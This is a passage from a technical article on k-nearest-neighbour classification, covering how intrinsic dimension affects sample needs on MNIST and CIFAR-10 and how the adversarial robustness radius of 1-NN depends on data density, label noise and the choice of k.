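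For classification, Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours*, extended Audibert and Tsybakov's result to data on a manifold, a smooth curved surface that may have any number of dimensions. If the surface has dimension γ, the best guaranteed excess error is of order

n^(−s(1+β)/(2s+γ)),

where s is the smoothness of η and β the margin exponent. This is the earlier rate with γ in place of d, and k-NN attains it. For s = β = 1 and γ = 13, halving the guaranteed excess error takes 181 times as many examples. For 784 dimensions the factor was 2 × 10^118.

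The theorem requires the density of inputs to stay between two positive limits on the part of the surface where inputs occur, and η to change gradually along the surface. The surface must also not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. Reeve and Brown measure this by its reach, the largest distance within which every point in the surrounding space has a single closest point on the surface. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. A sheet folded back on itself with a gap of 0.2 has a reach of at most 0.1, and a point's nearest neighbours in the surrounding space may then lie on the other layer of the sheet.

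MNIST meets these conditions only approximately. They require images to lie exactly on the surface, but small irregularities of ink and scanning push real images slightly off it. Reeve and Brown leave open the case where data lie only near a manifold.

Kpotufe's theorem also requires k to be at least V ln(2n), where n is the number of training images and V measures the complexity of the set of all balls. V can be as high as 785 for 784 pixels, so with 60,000 images k might have to be about 9,200, but MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a rate that holds for all inputs at once and depends on the intrinsic dimension, but the smallest k it allows is proportional to the number of coordinates and would be in the millions for MNIST. These theorems show why the pixel count need not determine the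 rate, but they do not guarantee a low error with 60,000 images.

Pope and colleagues tested the two kinds of dimension separately by training neural networks, rather than k-NN, to tell generated pictures of two dog breeds apart. When they raised the number of varying inputs to the image generator from 16 to 128, the networks needed more training pictures to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels on each side had little or no effect.

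### The spacing of MNIST images, recalculated

In 784 dimensions, the spacing n^(−1/d) was 0.99 for both MNIST training sets. With an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 15 it is much smaller:

| Dataset | Dimension used | n | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Abalone | 7 | 500 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 13 to 15 | 2,000 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 13 to 15 | 60,000 | 0.43 to 0.48 |
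| CIFAR-10 | 26 to 35 | 50,000 | 0.66 to 0.73 |

With a dimension of 13, the full MNIST training set is about as dense as the Abalone sample. The 2,000 images of 1s and 7s are sparser, but perhaps less so than the table indicates. If these two digits have a dimension of only 9, close to the estimate for the digit 1 alone, their spacing is also 0.43.

The comparison favours MNIST in one respect, because Abalone's intrinsic dimension is probably below 7. Larger abalones tend to be longer, wider and heavier, so the seven measurements rise and fall together. If they varied in only three independent directions, the spacing would be 0.13.

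Blank pixels explain little of the drop from 784 dimensions to an intrinsic dimension of about 13. Pixels that are zero in every image add nothing to the intrinsic dimension, but there may be fewer of them than the image layout suggests. Each digit fits in a 20 by 20 box, which leaves 384 pixels outside it, but the box is not in the same place in every image because the makers of MNIST positioned each digit by its centre of mass.

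Blank pixels limit the dimension somewhat even when they differ from image to image. Kpotufe points out that vectors with at most m nonzero coordinates have a local dimension of at most m, and m is 400 for MNIST. But 60,000 points in 400 dimensions would still have a spacing of 0.97, so most of the reduction must come from the way pixels vary together inside the box. For example, slanting a digit or thickening its stroke changes many pixels at once.

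### Test errors with raw pixels and better distances

LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, list results that various researchers obtained with the standard 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. For k-NN on all ten digits, they include:

| Distance and preparation of the images | Test error | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw pixels | 5.0% | LeCun and co-authors, 1998 |
| Euclidean, raw pixels | 3.09% | Kenneth Wilder, undated |
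| Euclidean, deskewed | 2.4% | LeCun and co-authors, 1998 |
| Euclidean, deskewed, cleaned and blurred | 1.80% | Kenneth Wilder, undated |
| Tangent distance, 16 by 16 pixels | 1.1% | LeCun and co-authors, 1998 |
| Shape context matching | 0.63% | Belongie and co-authors, 2002 |
| Deformation model | 0.52% | Keysers and co-authors, 2007 |

The two results for raw pixels differ by 191 test images, far more than chance would explain on the same test set. The list doesn't give k for either, and the experimenters may have prepared the images differently. Even the higher of the two error rates is well below the 12.0% of a linear classifier on raw pixels.

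The test is also harder than a random split would be, because no writer contributed to both the training set and the test set. According to LeCun and colleagues, the training images came from about 250 writers, or roughly 240 images each. Many of the 60,000 training examples are therefore in the same handwriting, while the theory assumes that examples are independent.

Raw pixel distance is a crude measure of how alike two digits are. If a vertical stroke is 20 pixels high and one pixel wide, with black as 1 and white as 0, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, so the moved copy is √40 ≈ 6.3 away from the original. A blank image is only √20 ≈ 4.5 away. Moving the stroke by ten pixels also gives 6.3, so the distance doesn't distinguish a small shift from a large one.

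Thicker strokes reduce this problem. If the stroke is three pixels wide, a shift of one pixel still gives a distance of 6.3, but a shift of three or more gives 11.0. Blurring also helps by making nearby strokes overlap.

Deskewing removes differences in slant before k-NN computes any distances. It finds the main axis of the digit and shifts the rows of pixels sideways until that axis is vertical. In the 1998 results, this cut the error from 5.0% to 2.4%. The covering calculation does not account for an improvement this large, since going from 13 dimensions to 12 only reduces the spacing from 0.43 to 0.40. The calculation treats all directions as equally long, but a change in slant moves much of the stroke and can put a large distance between two otherwise similar digits.

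Tangent distance handles several kinds of variation at once. Shifting, rotating, scaling, shearing or thickening a digit by small amounts produces a curved surface of images around the original. The method approximates this surface by a flat one and takes the smallest distance between the flat surfaces of two images, so two 1s that differ only by a slight rotation count as nearly identical. Flat surfaces keep the calculation manageable but approximate large changes poorly.

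Shape context matching compares points on the outlines of two digits by the arrangement of other outline points around them. Deformation models let each pixel of one image match a slightly displaced pixel of the other, and measure what difference remains. Their lowest error, 0.52%, is about a sixth of the better result for raw pixels, with the same number of training images. (A related deformation model had an error of 0.54%, and the difference of two test images between them means nothing.)

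Nearest-neighbour classifiers that used learned features also had errors of about 1%. Replacing the last layer of LeNet-4, an early neural network for images, with k-NN gave an error of 1.1%, the same as the original network. In 2007 Salakhutdinov and Hinton used NCA to train a network that turns each image into 30 features, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using these features had an error of 1.0%.

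Researchers have used the same 10,000 MNIST test images for decades, which may have led them to favour methods that do well on those particular images. To let others check this, *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed the full test set of 60,000 images, 50,000 of which had never been distributed. Plain k-NN has little to tune besides k, so its results are less likely to be inflated in this way than those of methods with many design choices.

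### How the error falls with more examples

Smith, Bourgoin and colleagues (1994), in *Handwritten character classification using nearest neighbor in large databases*, varied the number of training examples from 10 to 100,000. Each tenfold increase cut the error by more than half, and their best systems classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly. That accuracy is not comparable with the results for raw pixels, because they used a different collection from MNIST and tuned their systems automatically. But the experiment is direct evidence of how training-set size affects nearest-neighbour error on a fixed task.

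An error that halves with every tenfold increase in training-set size falls like n^(−0.30). For s = β = 1 in 13 dimensions, the guaranteed rate is n^(−0.13), which cuts the excess error by only 26% for each tenfold increase. In 784 dimensions, the cut would be 0.6%. With s = 1 in 13 dimensions, β would have to be about 3.5 to match the observed decline. That would mean very few images lie near the boundary where one label becomes more likely than another, which is plausible for legible digits. But we can't infer β from the decline, because the theorem describes the worst case and real errors may fall faster for other reasons.

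The nearest neighbour gets closer only slowly as the training set grows. If Spigler and colleagues are right about the effective dimension, going from 2,000 images to 60,000 shortens the distance to it by 20% on MNIST and by 9% on CIFAR-10. Halving the distance would take about 33,000 times as many images on MNIST and 34 billion times as many on CIFAR-10.

Yet the decline Smith and colleagues observed would reduce the error by a factor of 2.8 over the same thirtyfold increase. These figures are compatible because a small reduction in distance excludes a large share of the competing images. In 15 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 20% leaves only a thirtieth of its probability mass, so the vote uses images that resemble the input more closely than nearly all others do.

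Spigler and colleagues also measured how error falls with the number of training examples, n, for kernel methods, which learn a weight for each training example and give more influence to examples closer to the input. The task was separating odd from even digits on MNIST and two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. The error fell roughly as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10. Halving it therefore took about 6 times as many examples on MNIST and about 1,000 times as many on CIFAR-10.

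These exponents would be hard to explain if the pixel count were the relevant dimension. In Spigler and colleagues' theory, the exponent is 2s/d when the function to be learned has s derivatives and the kernel is not the limiting factor. An exponent of 0.4 would require about 157 derivatives in 784 dimensions, but only 3 in 15 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the required number of derivatives drops from about 154 to fewer than 2.

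### Separating the causes of k-NN's accuracy

MNIST's Bayes error must be very low. The best accuracy Pope and colleagues list is 99.84%, which suggests a Bayes error of at most about 0.16%, though luck and repeated use of the test set may have raised that accuracy somewhat. Cover and Hart's result also holds for ten classes, so with unlimited examples 1-NN on raw pixels would misclassify at most about 0.32% of images, twice the Bayes error.

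If 1-NN has roughly the 3.09% error in the table, about nine tenths of its errors on the full dataset come from having too few examples for that distance. In this sense k-NN has trouble with MNIST. It makes about 19 times as many errors as the best classifiers, but its accuracy is still about 97%.

A low Bayes error alone cannot explain such high accuracy with only 60,000 images. The best accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 is 99.37%, so its labels are also nearly certain, but 1-NN on raw pixels does far worse there, even with only two classes. CIFAR-10 has a higher intrinsic dimension, and the pixels of its photographs also depend heavily on things that have little to do with the label. A ship and an aeroplane against similar blue backgrounds can have more similar pixel values than two ships in different light.

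Low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that k-NN will be accurate either. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's grid construction with 13 dimensions and c = 2, the grid has 3^13, or about 1.6 million, points. For any classification method, some labelling of these points keeps the error above 1/4 with up to about 800,000 training examples, over 13 times the size of MNIST's training set. Estimates of intrinsic dimension cannot reveal this problem because the usual estimators don't use labels, as *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) notes. If someone assigned the digits to the MNIST images at random, the estimate would stay the same, but k-NN could do no better than guessing.

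k-NN does well on MNIST because images of the same digit also tend to be close together in pixel space. The class boundaries pass through regions with few images, so even a fairly distant neighbour usually has the right label. Pope and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about neural networks. On pairs of classes from four real datasets, the number of examples needed mostly followed the intrinsic dimension, but there were exceptions, and they name the separation between classes as another likely factor.

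How much k-NN benefits from this favourable arrangement depends on the number of training examples. Extrapolating back from the 3.09% error at the rate Smith and colleagues observed gives an error of about 9% for all ten digits with 2,000 training images. The 2018 experiments also used 2,000 training images, but only of 1s and 7s, and 1-NN's error was at most about 1.8%. This is below 3.09% despite the smaller training set because the task was easier.

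High clean accuracy is easier to reach on raw MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The two have a similar number of examples and similarly certain labels, but CIFAR-10 has a higher intrinsic dimension and pixel distance suits it less well. MNIST is also easier than Abalone, even though MNIST's training points are no denser, because an abalone's measurements leave its age group uncertain. Halfmoon's training points are far denser than MNIST's, and k-NN can come close to the Bayes error with 2,000 of them. But Halfmoon's two classes overlap, so clean accuracy can still be lower on Halfmoon than on MNIST's 1s and 7s.

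## How far an input must move before its nearest neighbour's label changes

Clean accuracy depends only on whether the training point nearest to each input has the right label, while robust accuracy also depends on how much farther away the nearest training point with a different label is.

### A distance that is always safe

Let a be the distance from a test input x to the nearest training point of the correct class, and b the distance to the nearest training point of any other class. 1-NN is correct when a is less than b. If an adversary moves x by a distance t, the triangle inequality limits how much these distances can change. The training point that was a away is now at most a + t away, and every training point of another class is still at least b − t away. The output cannot change as long as a + t < b − t, so

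robustness radius ≥ (b − a)/2.

Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove the same bound in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* and use it to compare 1-NN with neural networks.

Suppose b = 8. The bound guarantees a radius of 1 if a = 6 and a radius of 3 if a = 2. Both cases count equally towards clean accuracy because 1-NN is correct in each, but an adversary who can move x by 2 might succeed when a = 6 and cannot succeed when a = 2.

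The guarantee is exact when x lies on the straight line between the two training points. To see what happens otherwise, call the correct training point p and the other one q. 1-NN switches from p to q at the plane midway between them. As x moves in the direction from p to q, the squared distance to q minus the squared distance to p starts at b² − a² and falls by 2‖p − q‖ per unit of movement. It reaches zero at the plane, so the distance from x to the plane is

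(b² − a²) / (2‖p − q‖).

For b = 8, this gives:

| a | p and q in opposite directions from x | At right angles | In the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |

Distances concentrate in high dimensions, so x, p and q are often about equally far from one another. In that case ‖p − q‖ is close to the average of a and b, and the plane is about b − a from x, twice the guaranteed distance.

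### The exact radius

Crossing the plane between p and q may not change the output, because another training point of the correct class may be closer than q there. Suppose x is at (0, 0), the correct class has training points at (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the other class has one at (4, 0). Then a = 3 and b = 4, so the guaranteed distance is 0.5. The plane midway between (0, 3) and (4, 0) is 0.7 away, and the shortest route to it ends at (0.56, −0.42). But the nearest training point to that location is (0, −3), so the output is still correct. To change the output, the input must move at least as close to (4, 0) as to either correct point. The nearest such location is (0.875, 0), so the exact radius is 0.875.

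The closest training point with a wrong label may not be the one whose region is closest, either. In the earlier example with five training points, the shortest route to a different output (0.63) led into the region around (−2, 1), although (0, 2) had the same label as (−2, 1) and was closer to the input. Moving straight towards (0, 2) changes the output after a distance of 0.75.

An exact calculation must therefore consider the region around every training point of another class. For each such point q, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, find the smallest change to x that leaves it at least as close to q as to any training point of the correct class. Each comparison with a correct point is a linear condition on the changed input, so this is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. The robustness radius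 is the size of the smallest such change over all q.

The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of training points and coordinates, whereas the time to construct all the regions explicitly grows exponentially with dimension. A standard solver needed 20 seconds for one program with 6,000 training points. Wang, Liu and colleagues cut the total time for all the programs to about 3 seconds, partly by skipping any q whose midway plane was farther away than the best change found so far. In a sample of 100 of these programs on MNIST, the solution lay on an average of about 50 midway planes at once, so the distance to a single plane can be a poor estimate of the radius.

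For larger k, each set of k training points can have its own region. With 2,000 training points and k = 3, there are 1.3 billion such sets, so Yang and colleagues search only the regions that contain the closest training points with a different label. Like other attacks, this restricted search can overestimate the radius.

### How a shortage of data removes robustness

Adding a training point of the correct class can only enlarge the region that 1-NN assigns to that class, so it never reduces the radius at x, and adding a point of another class never increases it. If the classes are a fixed distance apart, b, the distance from x to the nearest point of another class, cannot fall below that separation. Meanwhile a, the distance to the nearest point of the correct class, tends to zero as the training set grows, so the radius is eventually at least about half the separation. If the classes overlap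 around x, b also tends to zero, and so does the radius.

Too little data therefore reduces robustness by increasing a. Robustness can fall long before clean accuracy does, because the output stays correct until a exceeds b. In the example with b = 8, reducing a from 6 to 2 triples the guaranteed radius, although the label was already correct. If a shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension, and b stays the same, this reduction takes 3^d times as many training points. That is 9 times as many in two dimensions, 2,187 times in seven and about 14 million times in 15, the effective dimension that Spigler and colleagues measured for MNIST.

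A training point is its own nearest neighbour, so a = 0 and its radius is at least b/2. As Hagai and Weiss note, 1-NN therefore has a robust accuracy of 100% on its training set for changes smaller than half the separation between the classes. By contrast, a published network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy below 5% against slightly different changes, and small alterations made it misclassify even images from its training set.

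But the result for 1-NN implies almost nothing about new inputs, because 1-NN would have 100% robust accuracy on distinct training points for small enough changes even if the labels were assigned at random. Hagai and Weiss extend their guarantee to test inputs only in the limit of infinite training data, where a tends to zero for test inputs too.

### Measured distances between classes

The separation between classes limits how robust any classifier can be. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it for several image datasets by finding, for each image, the closest training image with a different label. They used ℓ∞ distance on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1:

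| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |

All these distances are more than twice the size of the usual attack, so an adversary limited to that size cannot make two of these images with different labels identical. Two other datasets were not fully separated, because they contained a few duplicate images with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are separated, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust to changes of up to half the separation. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data.

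That classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible member, counting every input that could occur, not just those in the training set. Every input belongs to its own class, so a = 0 everywhere. 1-NN approaches this classifier as the training set grows, but the paper points out that the two differ on any finite sample.

The measurements are thus about b, the distance to the nearest training image of another class, while a shortage of data mainly affects a, the distance to the nearest one of the same class. On MNIST, moving a black stroke sideways by one pixel is an ℓ∞ change of 1, so two nearly identical images of the same digit can be farther apart than the closest pair of different digits. CIFAR-10's classes are also separated, yet 1-NN on raw pixels often mislabels its unmodified images because a is larger than b for those images.

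k-NN normally finds neighbours by Euclidean distance, which further limits what we can conclude from the ℓ∞ separation. An ℓ∞ separation of 0.737 guarantees a Euclidean separation of only 0.737, but we would need 2 × 0.1 × √784 = 5.6 to be sure that 1-NN withstands every ℓ∞ change of 0.1 to the MNIST training images. The actual Euclidean separation may be that large, since different digits usually differ in many pixels, but we can't tell from the ℓ∞ figures.

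Distances between sampled images also don't show how far apart the classes are in the whole population, because a larger sample could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such pairs must be rare if none appear in the test set. None of the 10,000 MNIST test images is in a close pair, so probably fewer than about 0.03% of new images would be.

A training method may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of training-set size.

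### The effect of intrinsic dimension

*The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) argues that 1-NN becomes easier to fool as the intrinsic dimension rises. If the number of training points within distance r of x grows like r^d, the tenth neighbour is about 10^(1/d) times as far from x as the first, or 3.2 times in two dimensions but only 1.17 times in 15. If the nearest training point, at distance a, has the right label and the tenth, at distance b, is the first with a wrong one, the guaranteed radius (b − a)/2 is 34% of b in two dimensions and 7% in 15.

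A small guarantee does not prove that a small change is enough, so they also derive a limit in the other direction. The adversary moves x in a straight line towards its k-th neighbour. As n grows, that neighbour becomes the nearest one if x covers slightly more than a fraction

1 − (2k)^(−2/d)

of the distance to it. For k = 10, the fraction is 33% in 15 dimensions, 16% in 35 and 6% in 100. The proof only covers fractions below one half, so for k = 10 it applies from about nine dimensions upwards.

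The theorem assumes Euclidean distance and a smooth distribution whose intrinsic dimension varies continuously around x. It counts a location as x's k-th neighbour if, on average, k of the n training points fall within that location's distance from x, so it doesn't guarantee success on a particular training set. In simulations with normally distributed data, the fraction needed fell as the dimension rose from 2 to 1,000 and as the number of points rose from 10,000 to a billion. On features that neural networks had computed from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, it also fell as intrinsic dimension rose, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The paper attributes the slower fall to having too few points for the limit to apply.

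*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper, recast the argument in terms of search rankings. Furon, a co-author of both papers, corrected one of its theorems in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020). He considered an adversary who moves a stored point towards the query, rather than moving the query. According to the theorem, the point always rises from rank 10 to rank 1 if it moves slightly more than a fraction 1 − 10^(−1/d) of its distance to the query, which is 14% in 15 dimensions. Furon showed that such a move works only with some probability. His formula gives about 39% for a move of exactly that fraction, in any dimension.

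These results measure the change as a fraction of the distance to the target, so a smaller fraction need not mean a smaller change if the distance is longer. As dimension rises, distances between uniform random points in a cube vary less relative to their average, but their standard deviation is about 0.24 in both seven and 784 dimensions.

The models also leave out class labels, which matters more for robustness. They keep the target's rank k fixed while n grows, which is realistic where classes overlap, because a point of the wrong class is then always among the first few neighbours. If the classes are separated, however, the number of correct-class training points closer to x than any point of another class grows in proportion to n, and so does k. The radius then stays at about half the separation or more, whatever the intrinsic dimension, but a high dimension greatly increases the number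 of training points needed for this to hold.

### Nearest neighbours and networks trained on altered examples

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) worked out how densely the training points must cover separated classes. They assume that each class lies on a γ-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, and that an adversary can start anywhere on a surface and move a distance r in any direction, including off the surface. The separation between classes is 2R.

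Suppose every point on a surface has a training point of the same class within a distance δ. Then a is at most δ and b at least 2R for every input, so the radius of 1-NN is at least R − δ/2. It is therefore robust to changes of size r if

δ ≤ 2(R − r).

They compare this with adversarial training, in which a neural network learns from altered copies of the training examples. They model this method as a classifier that gives the right output within a distance R of every training point and may output anything elsewhere. An altered input can be up to δ + r away from the nearest training point, so the classifier is sure to be correct only if δ ≤ R − r. The training points must therefore be twice as close together as for 1-NN, which requires about 2^γ times as many points (8,192 times for γ = 13).

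Both conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derived the exact requirements for two flat, parallel surfaces with R = 1. In this case, adversarial training in their model needs (2/√(1 + r))^γ times as many examples as 1-NN, or about 590 times as many when r = 0.5 and γ = 13.

The difference comes from directions that lead off the surface. Balls around the training points can cover a surface and still miss most of the space near it. In one of the paper's datasets, 450 training points lie on two square planes with sides of length 20, and balls of radius 1 around the points cover both planes. If the planes sit in a 502-dimensional space, the paper's volume formula shows that these balls fill at most 0.7% of the space within distance 1 of the planes.

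1-NN is less vulnerable to moves off the surface on which the data lie. If the surface is flat, moving x perpendicular to it adds the same amount to x's squared distance from every training point on the surface, so it does not affect which of them is nearest. Similarly, changing an MNIST pixel that is zero in every training image does not change the nearest neighbour. Such moves can affect neural networks, and *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) links the networks' vulnerability to the gap between the number of coordinates and the intrinsic dimension.

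The comparison is unfavourable to adversarial training because it assumes that a network can behave arbitrarily outside the balls, which a real network does not do. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also trained networks on the two planes, using examples altered by changes of size 1. They could still fool the networks with changes smaller than 1, and this became easier as they added dimensions. Increasing the training set from 450 to 1,682 and then 6,498 points helped, but 1-NN with 450 points was still more robust and made no errors.

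This dataset suits 1-NN unusually well. The training points form a regular grid on each plane, and if the two grids line up, 1-NN's boundary lies halfway between the planes, where it should be. If the points were placed less conveniently but covered the planes equally well, the exact condition for flat surfaces would guarantee robustness only up to r = 0.75. In another experiment, with two concentric circles, 1-NN classified nearly all altered inputs correctly, but the researchers had designed those alterations to fool a neural network.

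The same problem affects their most striking result on MNIST. They altered test images to fool a network that Aleksander Madry and co-authors had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. For changes up to that size, 1-NN did about as well as the network. At 0.5, the network got every image wrong, while 1-NN classified 78% correctly.

Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same mid-grey image, and a classifier can give that image only one label. No classifier's robust accuracy at that size can therefore exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%, so the 78% cannot be 1-NN's robust accuracy.

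Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, by repeatedly moving an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes. The altered images fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. Some had begun to look like the digit the classifier took them for, so their new labels were arguably not mistakes. One was a 0 that the researchers thought most people would read as an 8.

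## How much data robust accuracy needs

A larger training set brings correctly labelled training points closer to a test input, which makes 1-NN harder to fool. If some labels are noisy, it also brings wrongly labelled points closer, which makes 1-NN easier to fool. The amount of data needed for robust accuracy therefore depends on the label noise and on k.

### Noisy labels and a fixed k

Wang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed k, the robustness radius at x tends to zero as n grows if η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. They assume that η is continuous near x and that the inputs there have a density, though a density on a lower-dimensional surface would also be enough.

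For any small distance ε, the proof places m non-overlapping balls within ε of x. Once n is large enough, every ball very probably contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of each centre then lie inside its own ball, so no two centres share a neighbour and the m votes are independent. Each vote has some chance of going to either label, 0 or 1, so if m is large, both labels almost certainly occur among the centres. An adversary can then change k-NN's output by moving x less than ε to a centre with the other label.

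The table works this out for η = 0.95 everywhere near x, where the Bayes error is 5%:

| k | Clean error | Chance that a vote goes to label 0 | Separate neighbourhoods needed for a 95% chance of such a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 5% | 59 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.7% | 410 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 0.12% | 2,600 |
| 11 | 5.0% | 0.0006% | 520,000 |

With k = 11, clean accuracy almost exactly matches that of the Bayes classifier, because it depends only on the vote at x. An adversary can choose any point within ε of x and needs only one where the vote is wrong. As n grows, the number of separate neighbourhoods within ε of x eventually exceeds every figure in the last column.

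This happens slowly in high dimension. The radius of 1-NN at x cannot exceed the distance to the nearest training point with label 0. If one training point in twenty has that label, this distance is about 20^(1/d) times the distance to the nearest training point of either class, which is 4.5 times in two dimensions and 1.2 times in 15. As n grows, both distances shrink far more slowly in 15 dimensions than in two. Noisy labels therefore make extra data harmful to 1-NN mainly when the data are already dense, which is when nearest neighbours are expected to work well.

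### A k large enough for every nearby vote

Increasing k with n makes wrong votes rarer. For clean accuracy, k can grow arbitrarily slowly, as long as k/n tends to zero, but robust accuracy requires the vote to be right at every point within r of x, including the point whose neighbours happen to include the most wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues found a k that is large enough. They consider inputs x such that, for every location x′ within r of x, η exceeds 1/2 + Δ throughout the ball around x′ that holds a share p of the population. Here p is slightly more than k/n, and a mirrored condition covers label 0. With high probability, k-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at all these inputs simultaneously if k is at least a constant times

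√(dn log n) / Δ.

If η is reasonably continuous, and Δ and p tend to zero slowly enough as n grows, these inputs eventually include nearly all those at which the Bayes classifier has radius r.

For any single ball, the share of 1s among its training points is probably close to its expected value. But an adversary can search through all balls, so the proof uses uniform convergence, which guarantees that the share is probably close to its expected value in every ball at once. The condition depends on d because the set of all balls is richer in higher dimension.

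Dividing √(dn log n) by n gives

k/n ≥ √(d log n / n),

up to constants and the factor 1/Δ. The neighbours can only be close to x if k/n is small, so n must be large relative to d log n. This gives "large relative to the dimension" an exact meaning, one that is close to a large n/d. With the constants and Δ left out, the required values of k are:

| Dataset | d | n | √(dn log n) | Share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
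| Halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 174 | 9% |
| Abalone | 7 | 500 | 147 | 29% |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 784 | 2,000 | 3,452 | 173% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 60,000 | 22,700 | 38% |

The 2,000 images of 1s and 7s are too few for k = 3,452. The full MNIST training set is large enough for k = 22,700, but it has only about 6,000 images of each digit, so most of the votes would be for the wrong digits. (The theorem covers only two classes, and MNIST has ten.) Wang and colleagues considered a k of this order too high for practical use, so they modified 1-NN instead.

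These figures are useful only for comparing datasets. With the constants in the detailed version of the theorem and δ = 0.05, the required k exceeds n even for Halfmoon.

Under this condition, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the dimension. Keeping √(dn log n) below 10% of n takes about 1,460 examples in two dimensions, 6,100 in seven and 1.1 million in 784. But even a small share of the population can be spread over a wide region. If the inputs fill the unit cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 10% of them has a side of 0.32 in two dimensions, 0.72 in seven and 0.997 in 784. The theorem then guarantees little in high dimension, because hardly any input has a neighbourhood of that size in which η stays on one side of 1/2.

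### Whether k has to be that large

Wang and colleagues proved that their condition is sufficient but left open whether it is necessary. Later work and a simple count indicate that it is unnecessary.

The k nearest neighbours of any location are the training points inside some ball, and balls in d dimensions can pick out at most about n^(d+1) different subsets of n points. Suppose that all k neighbours have η of at least 1/2 + Δ. By a standard inequality, their vote goes wrong with probability at most e^(−2kΔ²). Even if all n^(d+1) subsets had a chance to fail, a wrong vote would be unlikely once k is well above

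(d + 1) log n / (2Δ²).

For a fixed Δ, a k of order d log n is therefore enough. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, which is about regression rather than attacks, proves a theorem of the same order. The theorem bounds the error in estimating η at every input at once, and the bound's noise term is proportional to √(d log n / k).

The larger requirement seems to come from the last step in the proof by Wang and colleagues. Their inequalities require √(k/n) to exceed roughly √(d log n / n)/Δ, but the theorem requires k/n to exceed that amount. Since k/n is smaller than √(k/n), the theorem's condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary.

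Without constants, d log n is 15 for Halfmoon, 44 for Abalone and about 8,600 for the full MNIST training set. For the 2,000 images of 1s and 7s it is about 6,000, which is still impossible. The difference matters for the amount of data. If k is of order √(dn log n), halving the side of the cube that holds the neighbours takes about 4^d times as many examples, or 16,384 times as many in seven dimensions. If k is of order d log n, it takes about 2^d times as many, or 128. (Both figures ignore the logarithm.)

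In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) prove a theorem about how small k can be. They replace the fixed size r with a region that adapts to each input. A point x′ is in the region of x if it is less than κ times as far from x as from the nearest input where the Bayes classifier would give the other label, or where η is exactly 1/2. Here κ is below 1, and as it approaches 1, the region extends almost halfway to the other class. For every such κ, the share of inputs that k-NN labels correctly throughout their regions approaches the Bayes classifier's accuracy if k grows faster than log n and k/n tends to zero. This can fail if k grows only in proportion to log n.

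In the counterexample, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η(x) = x. The training points form about n/k separate neighbourhoods. Where η = q, the chance of a wrong vote falls roughly like e^(−ck), with c = −½ ln(4q(1 − q)), so wrong votes disappear from a region only when k exceeds about (ln n)/c. For n = 2,000, this threshold is 9 where η = 0.95 and 372 where η = 0.6. Because c tends to zero as η approaches 1/2, setting k to a fixed multiple of log n cannot remove wrong votes everywhere.

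This answers the open question of how k must grow with n, though for a different definition of robustness. It does not show how k must grow with d, because d is fixed in the theorem while n goes to infinity.

The d in these conditions is the number of coordinates, which can make the problem look much harder than it is. Appending 1,000 zeros to every Halfmoon point raises √(dn log n) from 174 to about 3,900, more than the number of training points, although k-NN is exactly as robust as before. If the effective dimension of 15 could replace 784 for MNIST, the required k would be 478 of the 2,000 images of 1s and 7s, and about 3,150 of the full 60,000. No theorem here justifies that replacement for curved data. Even on a manifold, the noise term in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* contains the number of coordinates.

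### Separated classes

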